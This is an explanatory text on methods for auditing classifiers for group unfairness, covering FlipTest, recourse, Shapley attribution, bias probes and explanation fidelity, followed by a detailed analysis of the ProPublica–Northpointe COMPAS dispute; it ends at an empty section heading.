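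If three women have one, two and three years of experience, and three men have three, four and five, the nearest man to every woman is the one with three years. But FlipTest can use each man only once. If it minimises the total squared distance, it pairs one year with three, two with four and three with five. If an employer hires anyone with at least four years and rejects the rest, two of the women are rejected while their counterparts are hired. Nearest-neighbour matching would find no difference in treatment, because the man with three years is rejected too.

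The people whose decision differs from their counterpart's form the "flipset". FlipTest lists those who did worse than their counterparts separately from those who did better. With an exact pairing, the two lists are the same length only if the model approves both groups at the same rate. Two long lists of equal length are a warning that the model may be harming one subgroup and favouring another. FlipTest then ranks the features by how much, and how consistently, people in the flipset differ from their counterparts on each one.

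For the bank that penalises employment breaks, FlipTest would have to pair at least 200 women who had breaks with men who had none. The list of women who did worse would have 100 more names than the list of women who did better, and employment breaks would probably come first in the ranking.

Exact pairings change a lot from one sample to the next, so Black and colleagues trained a neural network to produce approximate counterparts. When they drew both groups from the same distribution, the two lists still contained 167 and 148 people, each about 3% of the data. An auditor can therefore expect some flips even when the groups do not differ.

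Their first experiment used a Chicago police dataset for predicting who will be involved in a shooting. They deliberately built a biased classifier that relied on age and drug arrests, which were more common among black people in the data. It rated 3,683 black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts it rated as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 black people it rated as low risk had white counterparts it rated as high risk. The ranking correctly put drug arrests at the top.

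The second experiment used invented job applicants with only two features, work experience and hair length. The model had been trained to hire men and women at similar rates, and it hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. But it rejected 715 of the 10,000 women while hiring their male counterparts, and hired 1,215 women while rejecting their counterparts. The women in the second group had much longer hair than their counterparts. The model was using hair length as a stand-in for sex to equalise the hiring rates, which disadvantaged short-haired women.

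These checks are useful because the right answer was known, but real audits are harder. Pairing can itself create misleading differences. In the Chicago data, the white people labelled high risk were all fairly young, while the black people labelled high risk varied more in age. FlipTest therefore paired some older black people with younger white people, and age appeared to explain the resulting flips.

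FlipTest also pairs people by their positions within their groups, even when the feature that separates the groups is relevant. If one group has more prior arrests, FlipTest pairs people with different numbers of arrests and reports a disparity. FairTest compares people with similar numbers of arrests and finds a much smaller disparity. Black and colleagues accept that FairTest is better when the feature can justify a difference in treatment, and they describe a flip as a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination.

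### What it would take to reverse a rejection

Two groups can have the same rejection rate while one finds it much harder to turn a rejection into an approval. Researchers call such a change "recourse", and the average effort it requires from a group's members is the group's "burden".

Averages can mislead here too. In *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) imagine ten employees, five of each of two races, whom a model has refused promotion. The average effort needed to reverse the refusal is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, but the second average is higher only because one person needs an effort of 6. If nobody can realistically manage more than 2, four of the five employees of the second race can win promotion, compared with three of the five of the first.

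Their program, FACTS, looks for such differences in subgroups. It lists combinations of features that are common among rejected people of both sexes, and takes possible changes from combinations that are common among approved people. It applies each change to everyone in a subgroup, reruns the model and calculates the change's effectiveness:

effectiveness = people whose rejection the change reverses / people in the subgroup

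It then compares the sexes, for example by the cost of the cheapest change that works for at least 70% of each.

Kavouras and colleagues tried FACTS on a model that predicts from census data whether people earn over $50,000. One rule it reported concerns white, married, full-time clerical workers in private companies. Moving to a managerial job with longer hours would reverse the prediction for 70% of the men. To reach at least 70% of the women, the change also had to include becoming self-employed, and it then worked for 74.5% of them. On the program's difficulty scale, the change women needed was 2 units harder than the one men needed.

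The finding is sensitive to the choice of threshold and fairness measure. The same three-part change worked for 80% of the men, while their easier options worked for exactly 70%. Had the threshold been 71%, the listed changes would have been equally hard for both sexes. FACTS ranked this subgroup first by the number of sufficiently effective changes open to each sex, but 10,063rd by the share of each sex that could obtain recourse.

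For a broader group of married, full-time clerical workers, FACTS gave an infinite unfairness score because no change worked for 70% of the women. But the program alters only features named in the rule, and this rule did not mention the type of employer, so FACTS did not test self-employment. A finding of "no recourse" therefore applies only to the changes tested.

The difficulty assigned to each change is also partly arbitrary. Kavouras and colleagues gave changing occupation a weight of 4 and changing marital status a weight of 5, and one of their top results is advice to get married. This is useless to a rejected applicant, but it shows that the model relies on marital status. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) restricts the search to changes people can feasibly make. PreCoF, a method described in *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), ignores difficulty and counts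 which attributes have to change most often in each group, which may be more useful to an auditor looking for a cause.

### Learning rules from pairs

A list of thousands of pairs is hard to act on. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a program that summarises them. Remi changes each person's protected attribute and any features known to depend on it. It labels the original and altered versions a "fair" pair if both get the same decision, a condition called a "fairness invariant", and an "unfair" pair if they don't. It then trains a decision tree to predict that label. Each branch that ends in mostly unfair pairs gives a rule describing where the classifier discriminates.

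In one example, a hiring program uses only college rank (lower is better) and years of experience. Belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank. Changing ethnicity alone would change no decisions, but Remi also adjusts the rank, and it found that 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants would have received a different decision.

Remi needed 97 rules to describe nearly all of them, but the program's code allows a much shorter description. The program hires most applicants if their rank is less than their experience plus 5, so the extra 5 points matter for applicants outside the penalised group whose rank exceeds their experience by less than 5. A decision tree that splits on one feature at a time has to approximate this diagonal band with many small boxes.

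Remi did better on a simple program for predicting reoffending. Of 6,908 people, 206 had predictions that depended on their sex, and the rule "aged 20 or under, with at most three prior offences" covered all of them. Akash and colleagues report success on five of six small programs with known logic (83%). In the sixth, the rules covered only about half of the unfair pairs.

They also used the rules as guardrails, sending any case that matched one to a human reviewer. In the hiring example, this reduced unfair automatic decisions from 2,250 to 2, but it also sent reviewers 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated consistently. These figures don't show whether the reviewers would decide more fairly.

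On 12 neural networks trained on census data, guardrails removed 42% to 56% of the unfair cases that Themis had found, and 87% to 95% of those found by another search tool, LIMI. These percentages overstate the difference, because LIMI had found far more cases and roughly 4,000 remained whichever tool supplied them. Remi learns only from the pairs it receives, so it can't describe discrimination that the earlier search missed.

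### What "had this person been of another race" assumes

An attribute flip is an experiment on software in which the auditor changes an entry and observes the model's response directly. A claim about what would have happened to a person had they been of another race is much harder to support, because race can affect schooling, income and address, and the auditor has to decide which of those would also have been different.

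Kusner and colleagues' "counterfactual fairness" makes the assumptions explicit. In their study of law students, as Black and colleagues describe it, university grades and admission test scores depend on race, sex and a hidden quantity called knowledge. The auditor estimates each student's knowledge from their results, changes their race, and recalculates the grades and scores that a student with the same knowledge would have had. The classifier is fair if its predictions stay the same.

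Suppose an auditor assumes that a test score equals 150, plus 10 times knowledge, minus 6 for black applicants. A black applicant who scored 154 must have a knowledge value of 1, and would have scored 160 if white. If the cutoff is 158, the applicant was rejected because of race. But this conclusion assumes that knowledge is unrelated to race, so that the full 6-point average gap remains between applicants with equal knowledge. If half of the gap reflects unequal knowledge, the applicant would have scored only 157 if white, and would still have been rejected. The scores would look the same either way, so the auditor can't use them to tell which assumption is right. The auditor must also assume that the model omits no common cause of race and test scores, such as a family's country of origin.

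FlipTest and Kusner and colleagues' causal model gave similar results on these data. FlipTest found 835 black applicants who did worse than their counterparts, the causal model found 811, and neither found any who did better. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one method, but both could be wrong about what would have happened to a particular student.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that if social disadvantages are part of what race is, an applicant who is "the same except for race" isn't well defined, and better data would not solve the problem. Her objection is close to the philosophers' complaint about comparing black and white people "with the same income".

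Alvarez and Ruggieri accept part of this objection and draw on her idea of "fairness given the difference". They let other features change along with the protected attribute instead of holding them fixed. This avoids comparing people as if race affected nothing else, but a causal model must still specify how much each feature would change, so the method answers the objection only for those who accept the model. FlipTest avoids this problem by making no causal claim. Its pairs show how a model treats people in similar positions within their groups, not what would have happened to any of them in the other group.

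The objection is convincing against precise claims about individuals, but an audit can often do without such claims. Black and colleagues point out that US disparate impact law and British indirect discrimination law do not require proof that the protected attribute caused the decision. The bank's auditor can therefore test the model without imagining what a particular woman's career would have been had she been a man. The auditor can change applicants' sex and report that no decision changes, then remove the employment breaks from the same applications. If the model now approves 70% of both men and women, the breaks account for the gap, and the auditor can use repayment records to check whether the bank had a good reason to penalise them.

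## Attributing a gap to features and reporting it

The bank's auditor suspected employment breaks and tested them directly. When a model has dozens of input features, many could contribute to a gap between groups, and several may do so in combination. Feature attribution divides the gap into an amount for each feature.

### Dividing a gap with the Shapley value

The most common method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a payoff among players who had earned it together. In an audit, the players are features and the payoff is the gap:

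φ(k) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that leaves out k, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the gap when the model can respond only to the features in S. The sum runs over every such set. Equivalently, the auditor switches the features on one at a time, notes how much the gap grows when feature k is switched on, and averages this over every possible order.

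Suppose a bank's credit score starts at 100. An applicant loses 20 points for an employment break, 10 for heavy debt and another 20 for having both. The bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 30 |
| Break only | 10 | 20 |
| Debt only | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 40 |
| Average score | 91 | 75 |

The gap is 16 points. To switch a feature off, the auditor scores everyone as if they did not have it. With only breaks switched on, the averages are 96 and 88, a gap of 8. With only debt switched on, they are 97 and 95, a gap of 2. Two features can join in only two orders, so

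breaks: ½ × [(8 − 0) + (16 − 2)] = 11

debt: ½ × [(2 − 0) + (16 − 8)] = 5

The amounts add up to 16. The extra penalty for having both problems accounts for 6 points of the gap, and the Shapley value splits those equally between the two features.

The answer depends on how the auditor switches a feature off. If the auditor scores everyone as if they *did* have a break or heavy debt, the same calculation attributes 13 points to breaks and 3 to debt. Neither choice is wrong, so a report that gives Shapley values should also state the baseline.

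### Joining fairness measures to Shapley values

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses the Shapley value twice. In the first stage, the players are the groups, such as men and women. The payoff is one of the model's rates, such as its true positive rate, divided by the rate a random classifier would achieve. The difference between the two groups' Shapley values equals the difference between their rates on that scale, so it is zero exactly when the model meets the fairness standard. The second stage divides each group's value among the features and compares the amounts.

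The first stage is mathematically neat but gives the auditor the same gap as before. The second is more useful because it tests each feature's contribution for significance.

The method was tested on census data, with a model that used four features to predict who earned over $50,000. The model's true positive rates for men and women differed by about 24 percentage points, or 0.482 after dividing the gap by 0.5. The tests also covered other rules for sharing the payoff among features, including equal surplus, which credits each feature with what it achieves alone and splits the remainder equally.

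| Feature | Shapley value | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.218 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Positive amounts widen the gap and negative amounts narrow it. Age and hours widen it under both rules, but age's share almost doubles from one rule to the other. Education's amount changes sign, though it isn't significant under either rule. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues handle such disagreements by a majority vote among five rules. This vote is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the five rules is the average of the two in the table.

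They then applied a standard correction that equalises error rates, which cut the gap from 0.482 to a non-significant 0.047. Their figures imply that the correction worked mainly by making the model worse for men. Men's true positive rate fell from about 84% to 69%, while women's rose from about 60% to 66%.

An auditor should look at how much a feature changes each group's outcomes, as well as the difference between the groups. If income raises approval rates for both sexes but more for men, reducing its influence narrows the gap by lowering both rates. Reducing the influence of a feature that raises men's approval rate but lowers women's can instead raise the rate for women.

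### Showing where along a feature the gap changes

A single amount for "age" does not tell the bank which ages have the problem. Giannopoulos, Sacharidis and colleagues (2023), in *FALE*, show this with a plot. FALE divides a feature such as age into ranges. For the people in each range, it sets everyone's age to the top of the range and measures the gap between men and women, then does the same with the bottom of the range. It adds up the changes from the youngest range to the oldest:

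FALE(x) = Σ [gap at top of range − gap at bottom of range]

The sum covers every range up to age x, and the program then shifts the curve so that its average is zero. Bars show how many men and women fall in each range, so readers can see where the curve depends on very few people.

In a demonstration on census data, the model predicted high incomes for men 17.7 percentage points more often than for women. The plot showed a larger gap among middle-aged people and a slightly smaller one among young people.

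Giannopoulos and colleagues interpret the curve's height at each age as the difference between the gap at that age and the overall gap. But the curve adds up the model's responses to altered ages, and real 50-year-olds differ from real 30-year-olds in more than age. An auditor who sees a peak should calculate the actual gap in that age range before reporting it.

Their example formula also ignores the direction of the gap, which matters in the loan example. Men lead by 20 points among younger applicants, and women lead by 20 points among older ones. The gap is the same size in both age groups, so the curve is flat if approval depends only on sex and age. A version that kept the sign would show a 40-point change between them.

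### Bias probes

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) keep the sign of the gap and also reveal less of the model to the auditor. The auditor submits one person from each group, say a man and a woman, and receives only the difference between the two decisions. The answer is 1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. If the men and women are representative of their groups, the average answer equals the gap in approval rates, however the auditor pairs them.

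Their program, ALeBi, chooses which pairs to submit and learns a function, the bias probe, that predicts the answers for other pairs. The auditor can then calculate a profile for each feature:

profile(z₁, z₂) = average answer among pairs in which the man has value z₁ and the woman has value z₂

In the loan example, the average answer is zero over all pairs, but 0.2 when both applicants are younger and −0.2 when both are older. The profile for age would therefore show a problem that can't be seen in the overall average.

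The program's ranking of features is harder to interpret. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income, rejects everyone else, and ignores sex. Pairing a rich man with a poor woman gives a difference of 1, and pairing a poor man with a rich woman gives −1. Income then appears to have a large disparity, although the model treats men and women with equal incomes identically. Ajarra and Basu rank features by the size of the profile over all sampled pairs, so a feature can rank highly just because it strongly affects decisions. An auditor usually needs to compare people from different groups who have the same value of the feature.

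The accuracy tests used the COMPAS reoffending data, German credit records and student records, with three types of classifier. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi generally estimated the gap more accurately than simple sampling or trying to reconstruct the model, though reconstruction had almost no error when it succeeded. ALeBi also lost little accuracy when the model's owner falsified answers. In one COMPAS test with a high rate of falsified answers, its error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from reconstruction rose from zero to 0.074.

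The evidence on interpretability is much thinner. It consists of rankings and plots, which suggest, for example, that disparities on COMPAS are larger for non-white people with several earlier arrests. Nobody tested whether the plots would reveal a known bias planted in advance, or asked auditors what they understood from them.

### Tracing a gap to the training data

Features describe how a model produces a gap, but the cause may lie in the records it learned from. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, present Gopher, which looks for a describable set of training records whose removal would reduce the gap. It calculates

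responsibility = (original gap − gap after removing the records and retraining) / original gap

A value of 0.5 means removing the records halves the gap. Retraining the model for every possible set of records would take too long, so Gopher estimates the effect of each removal mathematically. It searches through rules much as DivExplorer does, starting with broad groups and skipping those that are too small.

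The German credit data favour older people. Gopher selected women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training records, and removing them cut the age gap by 55%. In the New York police stop data, removing one set with 17% of the records cut the racial gap in predicted frisks by 26%. Gopher did less well with a neural network trained on census data, where its estimates were much too low and removing its best set cut the gap by 12%.

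Pradhan and colleagues call such a set a "root cause", but the records in it may be accurate. The older women in the German data mostly have good credit labels, perhaps because they repaid their loans. Deleting their records would shrink the model's age gap but leave the model with less evidence about older women. Gopher can suggest changing the records instead of deleting them, which raises the same problem if the originals were correct.

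The most useful result comes from the census data, where Slice Finder and RUMIE both identified marital status. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the income recorded for married people is household income, and that more of the married people in the data are men. A model trained on these records learns to associate married men with high incomes they may not earn themselves. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, would almost eliminate the gap between the sexes. An auditor who saw only a large attribution to marital status might blame the model for using it and miss the faulty income labels.

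### What an attribution does not show

An attribution describes a model, and when features are correlated, it can reveal little else. Suppose that the bank's younger applicants who have had an employment break are exactly those who have spent less than two years in their current job. One model penalises breaks and another penalises short job tenure. The two models make the same decision about each of these applicants and have the same 20-point gap between men and women.

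If the auditor switches features off as before, the Shapley value attributes all 20 points to the breaks feature in the first model and to the tenure feature in the second. If the auditor retrains each model without the missing feature, either feature alone reproduces the whole gap, so each gets 10 points in both models. The split therefore depends on the method and, when features are switched off, on which of the two interchangeable features the model happened to use.

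Deleting the feature with the largest amount may not help either. If the bank deletes employment breaks and retrains the first model, the model can learn to penalise short tenure and keep the same gap. Similarly, the negative amount for marital status in the census example doesn't prove that removing that feature would widen the gap, because a retrained model could use the other features differently.

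An attribution also doesn't explain why more women than men had taken breaks. The cause could be unequal childcare, which no change to the model would affect. The auditor still needs repayment records to determine whether the penalty is justified.

### When the explanation is less accurate for one group

Many explanations come from a simple stand-in model that imitates the real one. The stand-in's fidelity is the share of cases in which it makes the same prediction as the real model. Fidelity can be high on average but low for one group.

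Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this in four settings. They trained neural networks and simpler logistic regression models, then explained them with several methods. LIME fits a separate linear model around each case, while a small decision tree imitates the whole model at once. The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points, when these two methods explained the neural networks:

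| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Law student passes the bar | Five racial groups | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 2.4 | 2.3 |

LIME's fidelity was 21.4 points below average for the worst-served group of law students. The gaps between groups were usually much smaller when the original model was a logistic regression, which a linear stand-in can copy more easily. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features to keep explanations short. The group with the poorest explanations was not always a minority.

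Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a result that auditors can use directly:

stand-in's gap − real model's gap = average error for group a − average error for group b

An error is the stand-in's decision minus the real model's decision. If the stand-in's approval rate is 5 points too high for men and 5 points too low for women, it overstates the gap in approval rates by 10 points. Within each group, errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. In the income example, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. The stand-in would therefore give nearly the right gap in favourable rates while explaining individual decisions much less reliably for one sex than for the other.

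Training the stand-in to do better on cases it got wrong reduced the differences in three of the four settings but did not eliminate them. An auditor should report fidelity for each group and calculate the gap from the real model's decisions.

An owner can also deliberately deceive auditors by choosing a simple stand-in model that makes an unfair model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that explanations produced after training cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

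### Whether explanations help people recognise unfairness

Even an accurate explanation may not help its readers. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 online workers. Some styles were better at exposing a problem with the whole model, others at exposing inconsistent treatment of particular cases. The workers' existing views about algorithms also affected their judgements. An audit report may therefore need both an overall figure and a few individual cases.

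In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can recognise bias that works through a proxy. They added an invented sex attribute to real loan records and trained models that were biased against women. Some models used sex directly, while others used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college.

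The 350 participants each judged ten applicants after seeing the model's predictions, which were favourable for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed. The table shows the effect of adding the chart:

| | Model used sex | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | Down 0.89 | Up 0.11 (not significant) |
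| Participants' approval rate for women | Down 13 points | Down 7 points |
| Participants' approval rate for men | Down 4 points (not significant) | No change |

The chart helped people notice bias when it listed sex, but not when it listed a university. In both cases it led them to approve fewer women. Some participants used the chart to justify the model's prediction, for example by saying that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

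Participants then learned that the model had favoured men, and some also learned which universities were women's colleges. They then judged ten more applicants. Among those who had charts and a model that used university, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 and raised the approval rate for women by 10 points. Without charts, the same information lowered the rating by 0.42 but did not significantly change how equally people treated men and women.

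This before-and-after comparison had no group that learned nothing, so practice or the earlier questions about fairness may explain part of the change. People who had both charts and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The participants were also not loan officers. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues do describe a similar result from Wang, Liang and Yin's study of rental housing, in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the model was removed.

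An auditor should state the bias in words rather than leave readers to find it in a chart. For example, a report that says employment breaks reduce approval should add that 60% of the bank's younger women have had a break, compared with 20% of its younger men.

### What the report needs

A reader should be able to check the finding and see how the auditor got from a number to a judgement. Here is an example for the bank, which assumes that the auditor also checked 80 disabled applicants as a ninth group:

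| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and size | Younger women, 500 of 2,000 applicants |
| Comparison | All other applicants |
| Gap | 40% approved against 53%, a gap of 13 points (95% interval 6 to 20, adjusted for nine groups) |
| Groups searched | Nine: eight defined by sex and age, plus disabled applicants |
| Unresolved | Disabled applicants: the smallest gap the test would probably have found is about 21 points |
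| Standard | People equally likely to repay should have the same chance of a loan |

The number of groups matters because a 13-point gap is stronger evidence when it is the worst among nine groups than when it is the worst among nine million. The entry for disabled applicants keeps readers from assuming that no reported gap means no gap. The auditor should also record the model version, the threshold and the dates of the applications, so that the owner can repeat the audit after a change.

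The report needs a separate paragraph arguing that the gap is unfair, with evidence for each step. Younger women are 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan than younger men. When the auditor removes employment breaks from the applications, the model approves 70% of both groups. Repayment records show that people who have had breaks repay as reliably as everyone else. Under the stated standard, the penalty for breaks is unjustified, and it falls mainly on women. If the bank disagrees, it can dispute the repayment evidence or the standard.

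Older men also have a 40% approval rate, and their gap is just as large, with equally strong statistical evidence. But the auditor has found no explanation for it, and older men may differ from other applicants in ways that affect repayment. The report should list their gap as a disparity that needs further investigation, without calling it unfair.

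## Audits in criminal justice

The best-known audit of a classifier concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it (now called equivant), applied a different measure of fairness to the same records and replied that the scores were equally predictive for black and white defendants.

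### What ProPublica collected

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* began with the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, which the journalists obtained through a public records request. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

Northpointe labels COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in people with those scores.

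The journalists then matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court hearing and charges for older crimes did not count.

### Error rates and the regression

ProPublica calculated error rates for 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

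| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Flagged, of these (false positive rate) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Not flagged, of these (false negative rate) | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |

The gap in false positive rates is 21 percentage points, about 13 times its standard error, so it is not due to chance. The gap also does not depend on counting medium scores as flags. When ProPublica counted only high scores, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

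The published comparison of black and white defendants leaves out the other 1,064 defendants, many of them Hispanic. Subtracting the counts for black and white defendants from the totals gives a false positive rate of 19% and a false negative rate of 58% for this group.

ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. The model used race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether the person later reoffended to predict whether they would get a medium or high score. ProPublica reported that, after adjusting for the other factors, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score.

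The "45% more likely" figure applies only to a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, who had no prior offences and did not reoffend. Under the regression, his chance of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so the black defendant is only 26% more likely to get such a score. The regression shows a racial difference in both cases, but the 45% figure overstates the relative difference for people with longer records.

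### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe compared how often people with the same label reoffended. Among flagged defendants, 63% of black people and 59% of white people did. Overall accuracy was also similar, with COMPAS correctly ranking the risk of two defendants about 62% of the time for both races.

These figures help a judge who sees the score and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The false positive rate, which is the chance of being wrongly flagged, matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend. Because black defendants in these records had a higher rearrest rate, Chouldechova's equation implies that COMPAS could not have equalised the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of a flag across racial groups.

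ProPublica therefore established that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black people more often than white people. It did not establish that COMPAS scored people with equal risk differently by race. Northpointe established that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at roughly the same rate. This doesn't rule out discrimination, as the earlier example of the bank that scores people by postcode shows.

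The score was also not quite equally predictive for black and white defendants. Among people with low scores, 35% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants. ProPublica also compared how quickly people reoffended, using a Cox regression, which allows for different lengths of follow-up. White defendants with high scores reoffended at 3.6 times the rate of those with low scores, while the ratio for black defendants was 3.0. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race, although the difference between these ratios narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

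### The missing cutoff

Northpointe also criticised ProPublica's samples. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its logistic regression included only people with two years of data on reoffending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year dataset did not follow this rule.

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped such people if they had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. Removing them reduces the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction affects some measures much more than others:

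| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates stay the same because they include only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely change because COMPAS had flagged the 998 extra people about as often as other reoffenders (62% against 63%). ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

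The correction weakens Northpointe's defence more. In the corrected data, only 52% of flagged defendants reoffended, and the racial gap in how often a flag was right grows from 4 points (about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance) to 6 points (about 2.7). Flags were right more often for black defendants, so by this measure COMPAS overstated the risk of flagged white defendants relative to black ones. Northpointe had used ProPublica's data in its reply without noticing the error.

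The error matters beyond this dispute because many researchers test new fairness methods on the same files. Barenstein calls them perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and found that most researchers used them without checking how ProPublica built them. For example, both base rates that Chouldechova used are too high. The error affects methods that measure calibration or predict reoffending more than methods that compare false positive rates.

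Even a corrected dataset would be a narrow benchmark, since it covers one county and people scored over about 15 months. Some research "on COMPAS" audits classifiers trained on these records rather than COMPAS itself. Ajarra and Basu, for instance, trained their own classifiers, so their results don't describe the tool that Broward County used.

### What a secret formula leaves open

ProPublica had COMPAS's scores but could not submit new cases to it. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed that its formula included education and employment but withheld the calculations. Northpointe derives the scores from 137 questions. In its later *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that most of these questions concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

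ProPublica's regression included neither education nor employment, so part of the racial difference it found may be omitted-variable bias.

Rudin, Wang and Coker, in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to infer parts of the COMPAS formula from public records. The score did not seem to depend linearly on age, contrary to the developer's description. After they subtracted an estimated curve for age, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. They argued that ProPublica had found a racial effect because it assumed a linear relationship with age.

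The regression in ProPublica's published method controls for age using three bands, which can make a score that ignores race look biased. Suppose a score flags everyone under 21 and nobody aged 21 to 24. If 60% of black defendants under 25 are under 21, compared with 40% of white ones, a regression that puts everyone under 25 in one band will show a 20-point racial gap in that band.

This is a good objection to ProPublica's regression, but it doesn't address the gap in error rates. It also shows only that the data can be explained without race, not that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin and colleagues reported that scores may often be miscomputed, which could add years to someone's prison sentence. An auditor with access to the model could test directly whether it uses race by changing the inputs, and could check for miscomputed scores by recalculating a sample.

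### Arrests and detention

Both sides also treated arrest as if it were crime. Suppose that police caught every black defendant who reoffended, but that 10% of the white defendants recorded as not reoffending had in fact reoffended without being caught. Suppose also that COMPAS had flagged about half of these uncaught reoffenders, as it did with the white reoffenders who were caught.

On Barenstein's corrected figures, the actual false positive rate for white defendants would then be 20% instead of 23%, slightly widening the racial gap. But the share of flagged white defendants who reoffended would rise from 49% to 60%, above the 55% for black defendants. A modest amount of undetected crime could therefore reverse Northpointe's comparison while hardly changing ProPublica's, though nobody knows whether 10% is realistic.

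Detention creates a separate problem, an example of selective labels. ProPublica excluded time in jail or prison from each person's two years, which is sensible because people in custody have little chance to commit new offences in the community. But someone who spent most of the period in custody could then drop out of the two-year sample. If judges detained people because of their scores, the audit would miss some of the people whom COMPAS affected most.

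There is some evidence that the labels affect decisions. Barenstein cites a study of the Broward data in which Bo Cowgill found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between score categories. A defendant who scores 5 may therefore fare worse than one who scores 4, although their estimated risks are similar.

### Sex differences and other risk tools

The argument about race drew attention away from a larger difference between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. The obvious remedy was a separate version for women, which Northpointe offered but Broward County did not use. The dispute about race, by contrast, was mostly about which standard to apply.

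Tests of other tools show why an auditor has to ask which measure a validation study used. ProPublica describes a 2006 study in which Kevin Whiteacre examined another risk assessment, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, among 532 men in a work-release programme. The tool wrongly classified 43% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 28% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp reached a more favourable conclusion in 2016 about the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which helps US probation officers decide how closely to supervise people after release. They examined about 34,000 federal offenders and found that black offenders scored higher on average, but concluded that bias did not explain the difference. Their findings are compatible with Whiteacre's because the studies covered different tools and populations, and because Skeem and Lowenkamp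 tested how well the scores predicted reoffending, while Whiteacre compared wrongful classifications.

Few independent tests of risk tools existed when ProPublica began its work. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had reviewed 19 American tools in 2013 and found that most had only one or two validation studies in the United States, often by the tool's developers.

### Testing the British police face search

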